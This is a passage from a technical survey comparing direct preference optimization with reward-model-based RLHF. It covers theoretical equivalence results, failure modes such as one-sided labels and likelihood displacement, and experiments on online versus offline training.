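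The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen summary and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by β times the probability that the policy gave to the wrong answer, here 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the score in this form doesn't limit which preferences DPO can learn. Two scoring functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, and every family of functions related in this way includes one of the form β log(π/π_ref). The proof requires a policy that can assign any probabilities, which no real network can do exactly.

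### What DPO saves and how it did in 2023

DPO avoids both training a reward model and generating outputs during training. Writing a summary takes one pass through the network per token, while computing the probability of a summary already in the dataset takes a single pass. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, mention sensitive settings such as learning rates and limits on the size of updates, as well as measures to control response length and exploitation of the reward model. DPO still needs the reference model's probabilities, but a developer can compute them once for a fixed dataset. The developer also has to choose β, and according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), results depend heavily on that choice.

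The original experiments compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

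Another test helps explain the gap. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true score, so Rafailov and colleagues could train PPO on that instead of a learned score. DPO still scored higher at the same distance from the reference model. Since PPO fell short even with a perfect reward model, its shortfall here came from the reinforcement learning. The test is therefore evidence against PPO as researchers ran it in 2023 more than against reward models.

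Best-of-n sampling is a better check on the reward model because it involves no reinforcement learning. On the Reddit posts, DPO's highest win rate also exceeded best-of-n's. On Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, DPO matched or beat best-of-128. That test had no working PPO baseline because the public PPO model the researchers tried never did better than Pythia-2.8B, a language model without preference training.

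### Why a reward model adds no information

The detour argument also has a more general form, which doesn't depend on DPO's particular loss. Swamy and colleagues base it on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a result depends on some source only through a set of data, then it cannot contain more information about the source than the data does. Here the source is what people prefer, the data is the set of comparisons, and the result is the reward model:

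$$I(\text{preferences};\ \text{reward model}) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences};\ \text{comparisons})$$

*I* stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The same holds for everything that comes later, including the reward model's scores for a million new summaries. Swamy and colleagues note that sampling isn't strictly necessary, because the reward model already determines the optimal policy and someone with enough computing power could calculate it.

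The inequality applies only if the reward model learned about people's preferences from the same comparisons as the policy, so it doesn't cover Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment, where the reward model had extra training data. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same data.

A learner can also have information without being able to use it. In a Sudoku puzzle, an example from Swamy and colleagues, filling in more squares adds no information once the given numbers determine a unique solution, but it makes the puzzle easier to finish. Scored summaries could help a policy in the same way. The inequality shows that a perfect learner would gain nothing from a reward model, but real networks train for a limited time on limited data.

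### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger result about the policies the two routes produce. Their Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference model, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy (a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability), and sets β to 1. An output's implicit reward is then log π(y | x). The crucial assumption is that the reward model can express exactly those scoring functions that some available policy expresses as log-probabilities.

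1. Both methods minimize the same loss on the same comparisons over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. If the direct fit finds the policy π̂, the fitted reward model is *r̂*(x, y) = log π̂(y | x).
2. Reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus then finds the available policy closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution proportional to exp(*r̂*). Since exp(log π̂) is just π̂, and π̂ is an available policy, reinforcement learning returns π̂.

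Theorem 2.3 restores the reference model. The target in the second step becomes π_ref exp(*r̂*), rescaled to sum to one, and DPO finds this policy. The theorem also assumes that, of all possible policies, the network can express both the one that best fits the comparisons with the reference model in the loss and the one that best fits them without it.

People's choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that fitting the policy directly and going through a reward model give the same policy for any pattern of preferences, as long as the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite optimum and the policy can take any form. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score per output can represent those preferences, but this limitation affects both methods equally.

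The other assumptions are harder to meet. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Two networks so different in size are unlikely to express the same functions.

| Assumption | In practice |
|---|---|
| The reward model and the policy can express the same scoring functions | Roughly true if both start from the same network, doubtful if their sizes differ |
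| Both methods use the same comparisons and the same loss | A developer can arrange this, but leading reward models train on a wider range of data |
| Every optimization reaches its exact optimum | False: training stops after a limited number of steps |
| The loss has a finite optimum | Often false when each pair has only one label |
| The optimum is unique | False for limited data, which leaves the scores of most outputs open |
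| Theorem 2.2: there is no reference model | False for most systems, and Theorem 2.3 removes the assumption |
| Theorem 2.3: the network can express the best-fitting policies | Rarely true exactly |

Swamy and colleagues assume a unique optimum for simplicity and note that the proof otherwise applies to whole sets of optima. The assumption matters in practice because a few tens of thousands of comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible summaries, so countless policies fit them equally well while treating all other summaries differently. The direct route and the route through a reward model have the same set of optima, but they may arrive at different ones because networks and training methods favor some solutions over others. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the route through a reward model did better even with closely matched networks. Shi and colleagues show that either route can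 do better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy falls short.

The theorems therefore rule out the argument that the extra step of learning a reward model is better in principle. Anyone who defends premise 3 has to show that a particular assumption fails and that its failure favors the reward model.

### One-sided labels and IPO

DPO has several known faults, but a fault supports premise 3 only if it comes from the lack of a separate reward model. If a better loss for training the policy directly on comparisons fixes the fault, then the fault is not a reason to train a reward model.

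The best-known fault appears when every label for a pair favors the same output. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite gap between the scores. With DPO, the policy can produce this gap only by giving the rejected output a probability of zero. It does this for any value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on the optimum.

One-sided labels are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one summary, three labelers will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a single label is always one-sided. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two outputs per prompt and a single label for each pair, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the reference model. Real DPO policies stay somewhat close to the reference model, which Hu and colleagues attribute to side effects of training such as stopping early.

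Azar and colleagues trace the fault to what the objective rewards. In effect, DPO and the usual reward-model objective both maximize the log-odds of winning a comparison. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds 1.0 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of winning instead. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty always keeps some force. IPO needs no reward model either, and its loss for one comparison is

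$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}$$

In the worked example, *h* is 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the target is 1/(2 × 0.1), which is also 5, so the IPO loss is zero and this pair contributes no gradient, whereas DPO would keep increasing *h*.

Azar and colleagues also work out a case with two outputs that start out equally probable, where everyone prefers one of them. DPO gives the preferred output a probability of 100% for any β. IPO gives it σ(0.5/β), which is 51% for β = 10, 62% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 0.1. They tested both losses only on toy problems with three or four outputs, not on language models.

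One weakness of IPO, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains, is that it sets the same target gap for every pair, whether the winner is far better or barely better. If several people label the same pair and disagree, their conflicting targets average out to a smaller one, but most datasets have one label per pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* uses a reward model to tell wide gaps from narrow ones, which brings back the component that DPO removed.

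Reward models offer some protection against one-sided labels. In theory, their scores should go to infinity too, but Azar and colleagues observe that in practice developers regularize reward models, which keeps the scores finite and the policy closer to the reference model. DPO loses this safeguard. However, the safeguard only limits how closely the model fits the labels, and a direct method can do the same by using IPO or stopping training early.

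### EXPO and the faults of the shared objective

Hu and colleagues raise two objections to a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. In their view, the ideal policy's probabilities reflect people's preferences, so if 73% of people prefer summary A to summary B, the policy writes A 2.7 times as often as B.

Suppose the reference model is ideal for some prompts and poor for others. Hu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, no loss in the family can improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones. With DPO and IPO, this happens because every log-ratio is zero when the policy equals the reference model, and almost any set of labels then lets the policy lower its loss by moving away. The other objection is that, as β shrinks, the policy should approach the ideal mix of outputs, but DPO and IPO approach a policy that always gives the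 single most preferred output.

Their alternative, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), comes in two versions, neither of which uses a reward model or an implicit reward. One version adds two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}\Big)\Big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term fits the policy's own probabilities to the labels. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the policy from giving too little probability to outputs that the reference model would generate, and it needs only unlabeled samples from that model. The other version computes the share π(y⁺)/(π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)) and trains it towards a weighted average of the label, which counts as 1, and the same share under the reference model. If the reference model gives two summaries equal probability and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.5 ×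 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

In a test with three outputs and ideal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, EXPO with a very small λ recovered those probabilities, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first output. Hu and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's conversations and on film reviews. With GPT-4 as the judge, EXPO's responses won more often than those of DPO and IPO.

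A reward model would not fix either of these faults, because both come from the KL-penalized objective. Suppose the reference model already splits its probability 73% to 27% between two summaries, matching how often people prefer each one. Their true scores then differ by 1.0. With β = 1, the optimal policy under that objective multiplies the odds by *e*, which moves the split to 88% and 12%, even with a perfect reward model. As β shrinks, the policy also approaches always producing the single best output. Whether that loss of variety is a fault depends on the product, since a user who wants one good summary may not miss it.

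### Probability that moves to unlabeled outputs

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the worked example they were +2 and −3, but −5 and −10 would give the same difference and the same loss of 0.47. At −5, the policy would write the chosen summary about 150 times less often than the reference model does. IPO has the same weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits how far the ratio between two outputs' probabilities can move, but not how far each probability can move.

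This happens in real training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the preferred responses become less probable even as the loss falls steadily. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses dropped dramatically after DPO, including on test data.

Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the two labeled outputs lose goes to outputs that nobody compared. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this shift benign if those outputs are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. It reports cases in which probability moved to responses with the opposite meaning, including some where the model was trained on only one prompt with one-word answers.

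This fault is the best reason so far to want a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates those other outputs and the reward model scores them, so bad ones become less probable again if the reward model scores them low. Offline DPO doesn't evaluate them at all. A direct loss can still reduce the problem. EXPO's second term penalizes a policy that stops producing what the reference model would produce, and a developer could also ask people to compare the policy's new outputs.

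### Scores that the policy cannot express

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can take any form. Gopalan and colleagues show what can go wrong when it can't, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Their example has three outputs, A, B and C, with true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the outputs probabilities in the proportions *e*^θ, *e*^−θ and 1. At θ = 0 all three are equally probable. With only θ to adjust, the policy can't make A more probable without making B, the best output, less probable. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and A wins 73% of those.

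To fit that 73%, DPO needs a gap of 1.0 between the implicit rewards of A and C. In this policy the gap is βθ, so θ rises to about 1/β, or 0.1 when β = 10. A's probability rises from 33% to 37%, B's falls to 30%, and the average score drops from 2.00 to 1.97. Training has made the policy worse than the reference model, and the policy now ranks A and B in the opposite order from people. A different mix of comparisons could have moved the policy the other way.

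A reward model with a separate score for each output could fit all three pairs, however rare some of them were, and would learn that B is best. Reinforcement learning would then lower θ to about −0.05 and raise the average score to 2.02. A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but still far fewer than there are possible prompts and responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect that its implicit rewards cannot express the true scores.

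Their repair, AuxDPO, still trains the policy directly, but it adds extra variables to the DPO loss that can absorb the part of the scores the policy cannot match. To keep these variables from misdirecting the policy, Gopalan and colleagues restrict them to changes in score that would not alter the reinforcement learning solution. On language models, AuxDPO consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences. It has no separate scoring network, but its extra variables, like a reward model, can hold scores that the policy cannot express.

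## Fixed comparisons and comparisons gathered during training

Offline DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of outputs that people have compared, while reinforcement learning with a reward model trains it on its own current outputs, scored by the reward model. The two methods therefore differ in both the source of the outputs and how they are judged. Researchers often call the whole difference "offline versus online", which makes it easy to credit the reward model with a gain that came from training on current outputs.

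| | Outputs from a fixed set | Outputs from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| **People judge** | DPO and IPO in their original form | COACH, Cursor's Tab, online DPO with human labelers |
| **A model judges** | DPO on pairs that a model ranked in advance | PPO with a reward model, online DPO with a reward model, online DPO with a prompted language model |

Online DPO appears three times because its loss requires only a label for which output won. The current policy writes two or more outputs, a judge picks a winner and a loser, the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair, and the cycle repeats. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model as the judge and paired the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, instead prompted a large language model to choose, which showed that a policy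 can learn from fresh outputs without a trained reward model.

The usual RLHF procedure falls into two cells of the table because people judge a fixed set of outputs and the reward model then scores new outputs from the policy.

### Coverage

A fixed set of comparisons constrains a policy only on outputs like those in the set. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a small example. The reference model writes A half the time, B half the time and never C, and in the only comparison, A beat B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, however the remaining probability is split between A and C. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore fits the data as well as one that always writes A. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cannot return a policy that writes C, because the penalty is infinite for an output the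 reference model never writes.

This example relies on a one-sided label, which already causes trouble for DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem remains without such a label. Suppose the true scores are finite and the policy's implicit rewards for A and B are each 0.05 too low. With β = 0.1, A and B then each have e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the probability they should have, and the remaining 39% goes to C. The gap between their implicit rewards is still correct, so DPO's loss is no higher than for the optimal policy.

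The general result concerns **coverage**, which measures how well the outputs in the data represent those a trained policy might produce. Song and colleagues assume that the compared outputs come from the reference model. Global coverage then requires a constant *C* such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every output } y$$

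For any output, some possible policy always writes it, so the reference model must give every output a probability of at least 1/*C*. Song and colleagues prove that if this condition fails, a policy can closely match the true scores on the covered outputs and still have an infinite KL penalty. They prove a similar result for IPO. If the condition holds, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to *C* times the square root of its average squared error on the covered outputs.

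Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, meaning a bound on the same ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is enough because the KL penalty limits how far the optimal policy can move. If all the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*, moving away from the reference model can raise the average score by at most 2*R*. The optimal policy's penalty can't exceed that gain, so its KL divergence is at most 2*R*/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20.

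The theorem shows that offline DPO has weaker guarantees, but the guarantee for reinforcement learning can be weak too. A policy within a KL divergence of 20 from the reference model could still write one output half the time and make it more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as the reference model does. Global coverage is hopeless for language because there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible summaries of the length in the running example, so *C* would have to exceed 10²⁰⁰. Song and colleagues prove that some bad policies fit the data, but they don't prove that training will find them.

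Their proof for reinforcement learning uses bounded scores from a separate model and a KL penalty computed on fresh outputs. Computing the penalty requires no labels, so they added it to DPO. The resulting method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), trains the policy on the fixed comparisons with DPO's loss and uses new outputs from the policy only to estimate and reduce its KL divergence from the reference model. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Neither method used a reward model, so the gain came from the fresh outputs alone. PPO's published win rate in a similar setup was still higher.

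Poor coverage doesn't always do harm. Song and colleagues point out that because a network's parameters are shared across outputs, training on labeled outputs can also raise the probability of a better one that nobody labeled. In a version of their example, a policy represents three outputs with two features, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and starts with equal probabilities. If labelers prefer the middle output to the first, training shifts weight from the first feature to the second. Shifting one unit of weight changes the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both labeled outputs become less probable, which is the right result if the third output is the best, but DPO provides no way to check whether it is.

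### Five explanations for the online advantage

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful early attempt to explain the gap. An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of human labelers, relabeled every pair in four public datasets. In the offline arm, a 770-million-parameter policy trained on those pairs with the IPO loss. In the online arm, a preference model of the same size trained on the pairs and then labeled new outputs from the policy, which trained on those labels with the same loss. A preference model takes two outputs together and predicts which one is preferred, but otherwise serves the same role as a reward model.

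The online policies did better on all four datasets. They generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and their best results were higher. Both kinds of policy eventually got worse as training continued. Because online training used fresher outputs and also added a learned judge, this comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

In a follow-up test, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had produced, about 128,000, with the preference model's labels. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage of online training disappeared on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, conversations from Chat Arena, training on the shuffled pairs came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The outputs, labels and loss were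 the same whether or not the pairs were shuffled, so the difference came from whether the policy saw each pair when it was likely to write such outputs.

This result is evidence against a simple version of the coverage argument, in which online training does better because its data is more varied, but it doesn't refute Song and colleagues' theorem. The saved pairs cover the outputs that the online policy wrote, but a policy trained on them in another order can start writing different outputs, which no one judges. The result also shows a limit on what a reward model can add to a fixed dataset, since even 128,000 extra model-labeled pairs helped little once they no longer matched what the policy was writing.

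Tang and colleagues tested four more explanations:

- **Better outputs in the data.** They replaced the fixed pairs with outputs from a fully trained online policy. The offline policy still improved only slightly on its starting point. Offline training worked better when at least one output in each pair came from the starting policy.
- **More accurate classification.** Offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies managed about 50% or less and yet wrote better outputs. Skill at ranking old pairs was therefore a poor guide to the quality of new text.
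- **The type of loss.** With a loss that only makes the winner more probable and ignores the loser, the gap remained on most datasets. Shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the gap under this loss.
- **Model size.** Policies of up to 11 billion parameters still showed a gap. It shrank with size, but slowly.

The preference model classified new outputs more accurately than the policies did, but its accuracy fell as the online policy's outputs became less like the original data. A preference model trained once on fixed comparisons is therefore also limited by the outputs those comparisons cover.

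### Fresh outputs with a stronger judge

Guo and colleagues removed the reward model from online training. A small model, PaLM 2-XS, generated two responses to each prompt, and the much larger PaLM 2-L chose between them. Human raters preferred online DPO's summaries to offline DPO's in 64% of cases and the offline ones in 8%, with ties in the rest. For helpful conversation the figures were 59% and 20%, and for harmless conversation 60% and 4%. When raters chose among summaries from four policies, they picked online DPO's 58% of the time, far more often than those from offline DPO or from either of two PPO-style policies trained with reward models.

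These margins mix two causes, because the offline policy learned from human labels on a fixed set while the online policy learned from PaLM 2-L. Guo and colleagues varied the size of the judge, which helps to separate them:

| Judge for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% | 63.9% |
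| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% | 87.5% |

Another model, Gemini Pro, picked the winners in these head-to-head comparisons. When the judge used in training was no larger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO, although human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. Fresh outputs did not make up for the weaker judgments, and the large margin in the human evaluation depended on a strong judge.

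### PPO against DPO

Studies that compare PPO with DPO change even more variables at once. PPO adds a reward model, trains on new outputs from the policy and uses a different loss, so any of these differences could explain a better result for PPO.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on closely matched data. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of five datasets of up to 60,908 comparisons. DPO learned from the comparisons directly, while PPO used a reward model fitted to the same comparisons and took its prompts from the same dataset. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

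The choice of data mattered more. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 with the worst of these five datasets to 61.0 with the best. A larger reward model didn't add much either. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data, the policy's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, though its score on grade-school math problems rose by 5 points. If PPO's advantage came mainly from a more accurate reward model, the other benchmarks should have improved more clearly.

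Xu and colleagues included an intermediate method, which makes their study more informative here. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, DPO trains on the new pairs, and the process repeats. On Anthropic's conversations, an outside reward model scored the three methods' outputs:

| Method | Outputs in training | Judge of those outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
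| Offline DPO | Fixed | People | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | Refreshed in rounds | Reward model | 0.678 |
| PPO | Fresh throughout | Reward model | 0.718 |

Iterative DPO closed about three-fifths of the gap to PPO, but it added a reward model and fresher outputs at the same time. Moving from iterative DPO to PPO kept a reward model but changed both the loss and how fresh the outputs were. PPO had a modest lead over iterative DPO, with GPT-4 preferring PPO's responses 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28% of the time.

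On a safety dataset, offline DPO gave safe responses 72% of the time, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised that to 99.9%. PPO started from the same model and reached 99.6%, with far more helpful responses. The policies trained with iterative DPO had apparently become safer by being less helpful.

Xu and colleagues' most dramatic results come from programming contests, but these results are not evidence for reward models, because none was used. The feedback in every training run came from test cases, which check whether a program gives the right answers. On the CodeContests benchmark, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the starting model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and offline DPO none.

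PPO's results depended heavily on tuning. On another programming benchmark, a basic version solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, fewer than the starting model's 38.6%. Larger batches, normalized advantages and a slowly updated reference model raised this to 44.4%. So some of the early evidence for DPO, such as Rafailov and colleagues' film-review test, probably reflects weak versions of PPO.

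### How fresh the outputs need to be

In a later experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on user requests, using the same reward model to rank the outputs in every arm. In one arm, the starting model generated all the outputs. In the others, a copy of the policy generated them, and the researchers refreshed that copy every 10 steps, every 5 steps or at every step. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday instructions, judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length.

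| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | 78.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 83.1% |
| Group relative policy optimization | 75.2% |

This is much stronger evidence for freshness than the 2024 comparisons, because the judge never changes. It confirms the gap that Tang and colleagues found, and their observation that slightly stale outputs work almost as well as new ones. A second GPT-4 model gave lower win rates but the same broad pattern, with 38% for offline DPO and about 60% for the refreshed versions. The experiment doesn't test whether a reward model is a better judge than people, since every arm had one.

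The same study also weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that DPO is unsuited to hard problems even with a nearly perfect judge. On math problems, where a program compared the final answer with the correct one, offline DPO raised accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 53.7%. DPO with a refresh every 100 steps reached 58.9%, and group relative policy optimization reached 58.1%. Fresh outputs helped here without a reward model, and the choice of loss hardly mattered. The programming experiments used different tasks and models. But for one of the two programming benchmarks, Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO also sampled from the base model, so stale outputs may explain part of its failure.

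The tolerance for stale outputs would also reduce the time training spends waiting for human labels. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on user requests for 1,500 steps, so refreshing the outputs every 10 steps would require 150 rounds of labeling. If there were enough people to finish each round in five minutes, training would wait 12.5 hours in total, compared with 125 hours if it stopped for labels at every step. The number of judgments would stay the same, but people could make many more of them in parallel.

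### Mixing fixed comparisons with new queries

A developer who already has comparisons can still use them when training online. HyPO combines the existing labels with new, unlabeled outputs. Other hybrid methods start with the existing labels and collect new ones where they would be most useful.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) studies this approach in small decision problems. The learner models the reward explicitly, as a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and the fixed comparisons narrow this distribution before online learning begins. At each step, the learner draws one reward function from the distribution, takes the action that looks best under it, and updates the distribution with the result. The method also estimates each rater's competence so it can give less weight to unreliable old labels. Starting from the fixed comparisons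 significantly reduced the reward lost during learning.

Fresh sampling has a blind spot of its own, because a policy seldom shows its judge an output that it seldom writes. If a good kind of answer turns up once in 10,000 samples, a labeler who compares two samples at a time will meet it about once in 5,000 comparisons. A few unlucky early verdicts can make such answers rarer still. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus to DPO that grows where past comparisons are sparse:

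$$b(x,y,y') = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

Here ψ is the difference between the internal features of two outputs, *V* summarizes those differences over all earlier comparisons, and γ sets the size of the bonus. If there is a single feature and *V* starts at 1, a pair that differs by one unit gets a bonus of γ before any labels arrive. After 99 similar comparisons, *V* is 100 and the bonus is γ/10.

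In each round, the current policy and a slightly older copy each write one output, a judge compares the two, and the pair joins a growing pool on which the policy trains. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains over other exploration methods. Their method has no separate reward model, so it is possible to seek out informative comparisons without an explicit one.

### If people could label fresh outputs cheaply

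In an experiment, a large language model can stand in for people who could judge every new output quickly and cheaply, since it can make as many judgments as training requires. Guo and colleagues compared two versions of online DPO, one with new pairs judged by PaLM 2-L and the other with pairs judged by a reward model trained on AI feedback. The version with the reward model won less than 30% of the time. Adding the reward model made the result worse, probably because it had learned from a fixed set of comparisons and the policy moved away from them. A reward model that kept learning during training might have lost less often.

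*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) starts from the same assumption. Its policy, Claude Haiku 4.5, learns to write plans for research experiments, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert. The paper treats direct training on the expert's scores as impractical but as the source of the best achievable result. It uses a proxy reward model to approach that result with far fewer expert judgments, and the reward model has no other advantage over the expert in this setting.

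The more labels a run needs, the cheaper each one would have to be. Guo and colleagues noticed a change in the policy after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 judged pairs. At the prices Liu and colleagues paid, that many human comparisons would cost about $26,000 to $180,000 per run. Even if labels cost far less, a reward model could still pick the best of *n* answers for a user who cannot wait for a human judge.

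A reward model also returns a graded score, while a comparison only records which response was preferred. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on scores from an AI judge worked better than training on comparisons from the same kind of judge, and that the scores agreed better with human judgments. People can give scores too, but single human ratings are noisier.

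None of this makes a reward model necessary for learning from fresh outputs. If labels were cheap but still limited, the remaining reason to train one would be that it learns more from each label than the policy does (premise 3). Swamy and colleagues' results with closely matched networks suggest that it does, but the comparisons of PPO and DPO cannot settle the question, because only PPO learns from fresh outputs in them.

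## Whether a reward model is easier to learn than a policy

Swamy and colleagues tested premise 3 with a more controlled experiment than the comparisons of PPO and DPO. They gave both methods the same human comparisons, starting checkpoint, optimizer and number of training steps, and the version with a reward model did better by 10 to 12 percentage points at every amount of data they tried. This is surprising because a reward model adds no information, and their equivalence theorems imply that two matched networks should lead to equally good policies. They attribute the difference to a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

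### One optimizer and two sources of pairs

Swamy and colleagues used Pythia language models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries to produce a reference model. The policy and the reward model both started from this reference model, and the reward model differed only in its scoring layer. They then trained both on the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons.

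In the offline arm, DPO trained the policy on those comparisons. In the other arm, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst summary of each post. Swamy and colleagues call this online DPO, but "reward-labeled DPO" is more exact because the model wrote all its summaries before training began. Its advantage therefore cannot come from generating new summaries as the policy changes.

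GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts. With that many posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 10 to 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also took a policy that had finished offline DPO, had it write 25 new summaries per post, and trained it on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The policy improved again, although the reward model had learned only from comparisons that the policy had already trained on. To check that the improvement didn't just come from GPT-4o misjudging the summaries, they also measured how well the policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and found that the second stage improved this measure too.

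### Simpler explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues consider six hypotheses and argue against five of them, with varying success.

Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded from their shuffling experiment. Swamy and colleagues reply that a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels these samples, so the labels add no information. This is an argument rather than a test, and a real network might still learn better from its own samples.

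Another possible explanation, DPO's weak control over how far the policy drifts from the reference model, does not seem to explain the whole gap, because both arms used the same DPO penalty and the gap remained. Swamy and colleagues add that a KL penalty computed on fresh outputs narrows the gap without closing it, and that SimPO, a direct method with no reference model, performs well on several benchmarks.

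Perhaps the reward-labeled pairs make the optimization easier. Both arms used DPO, so a better optimizer cannot explain the difference, but redundant examples can still make a solution easier to find, as in the Sudoku example. To test this, the researchers generated and ranked summaries for additional posts. This nearly tripled the number of training pairs but barely changed the win rate. The result counts against the idea, although the original batch might already have provided most of the benefit of redundant pairs.

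Reward models might also benefit more from varied data. They clearly would in a maze, where a reward model needs to learn only that routes reaching the exit without crossing a wall beat all other routes, while a policy must learn which way to turn in every cell. The human comparisons in the main experiment covered summaries from many models, so the reward model could have had this advantage. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset in which the starting model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o picked the winner.

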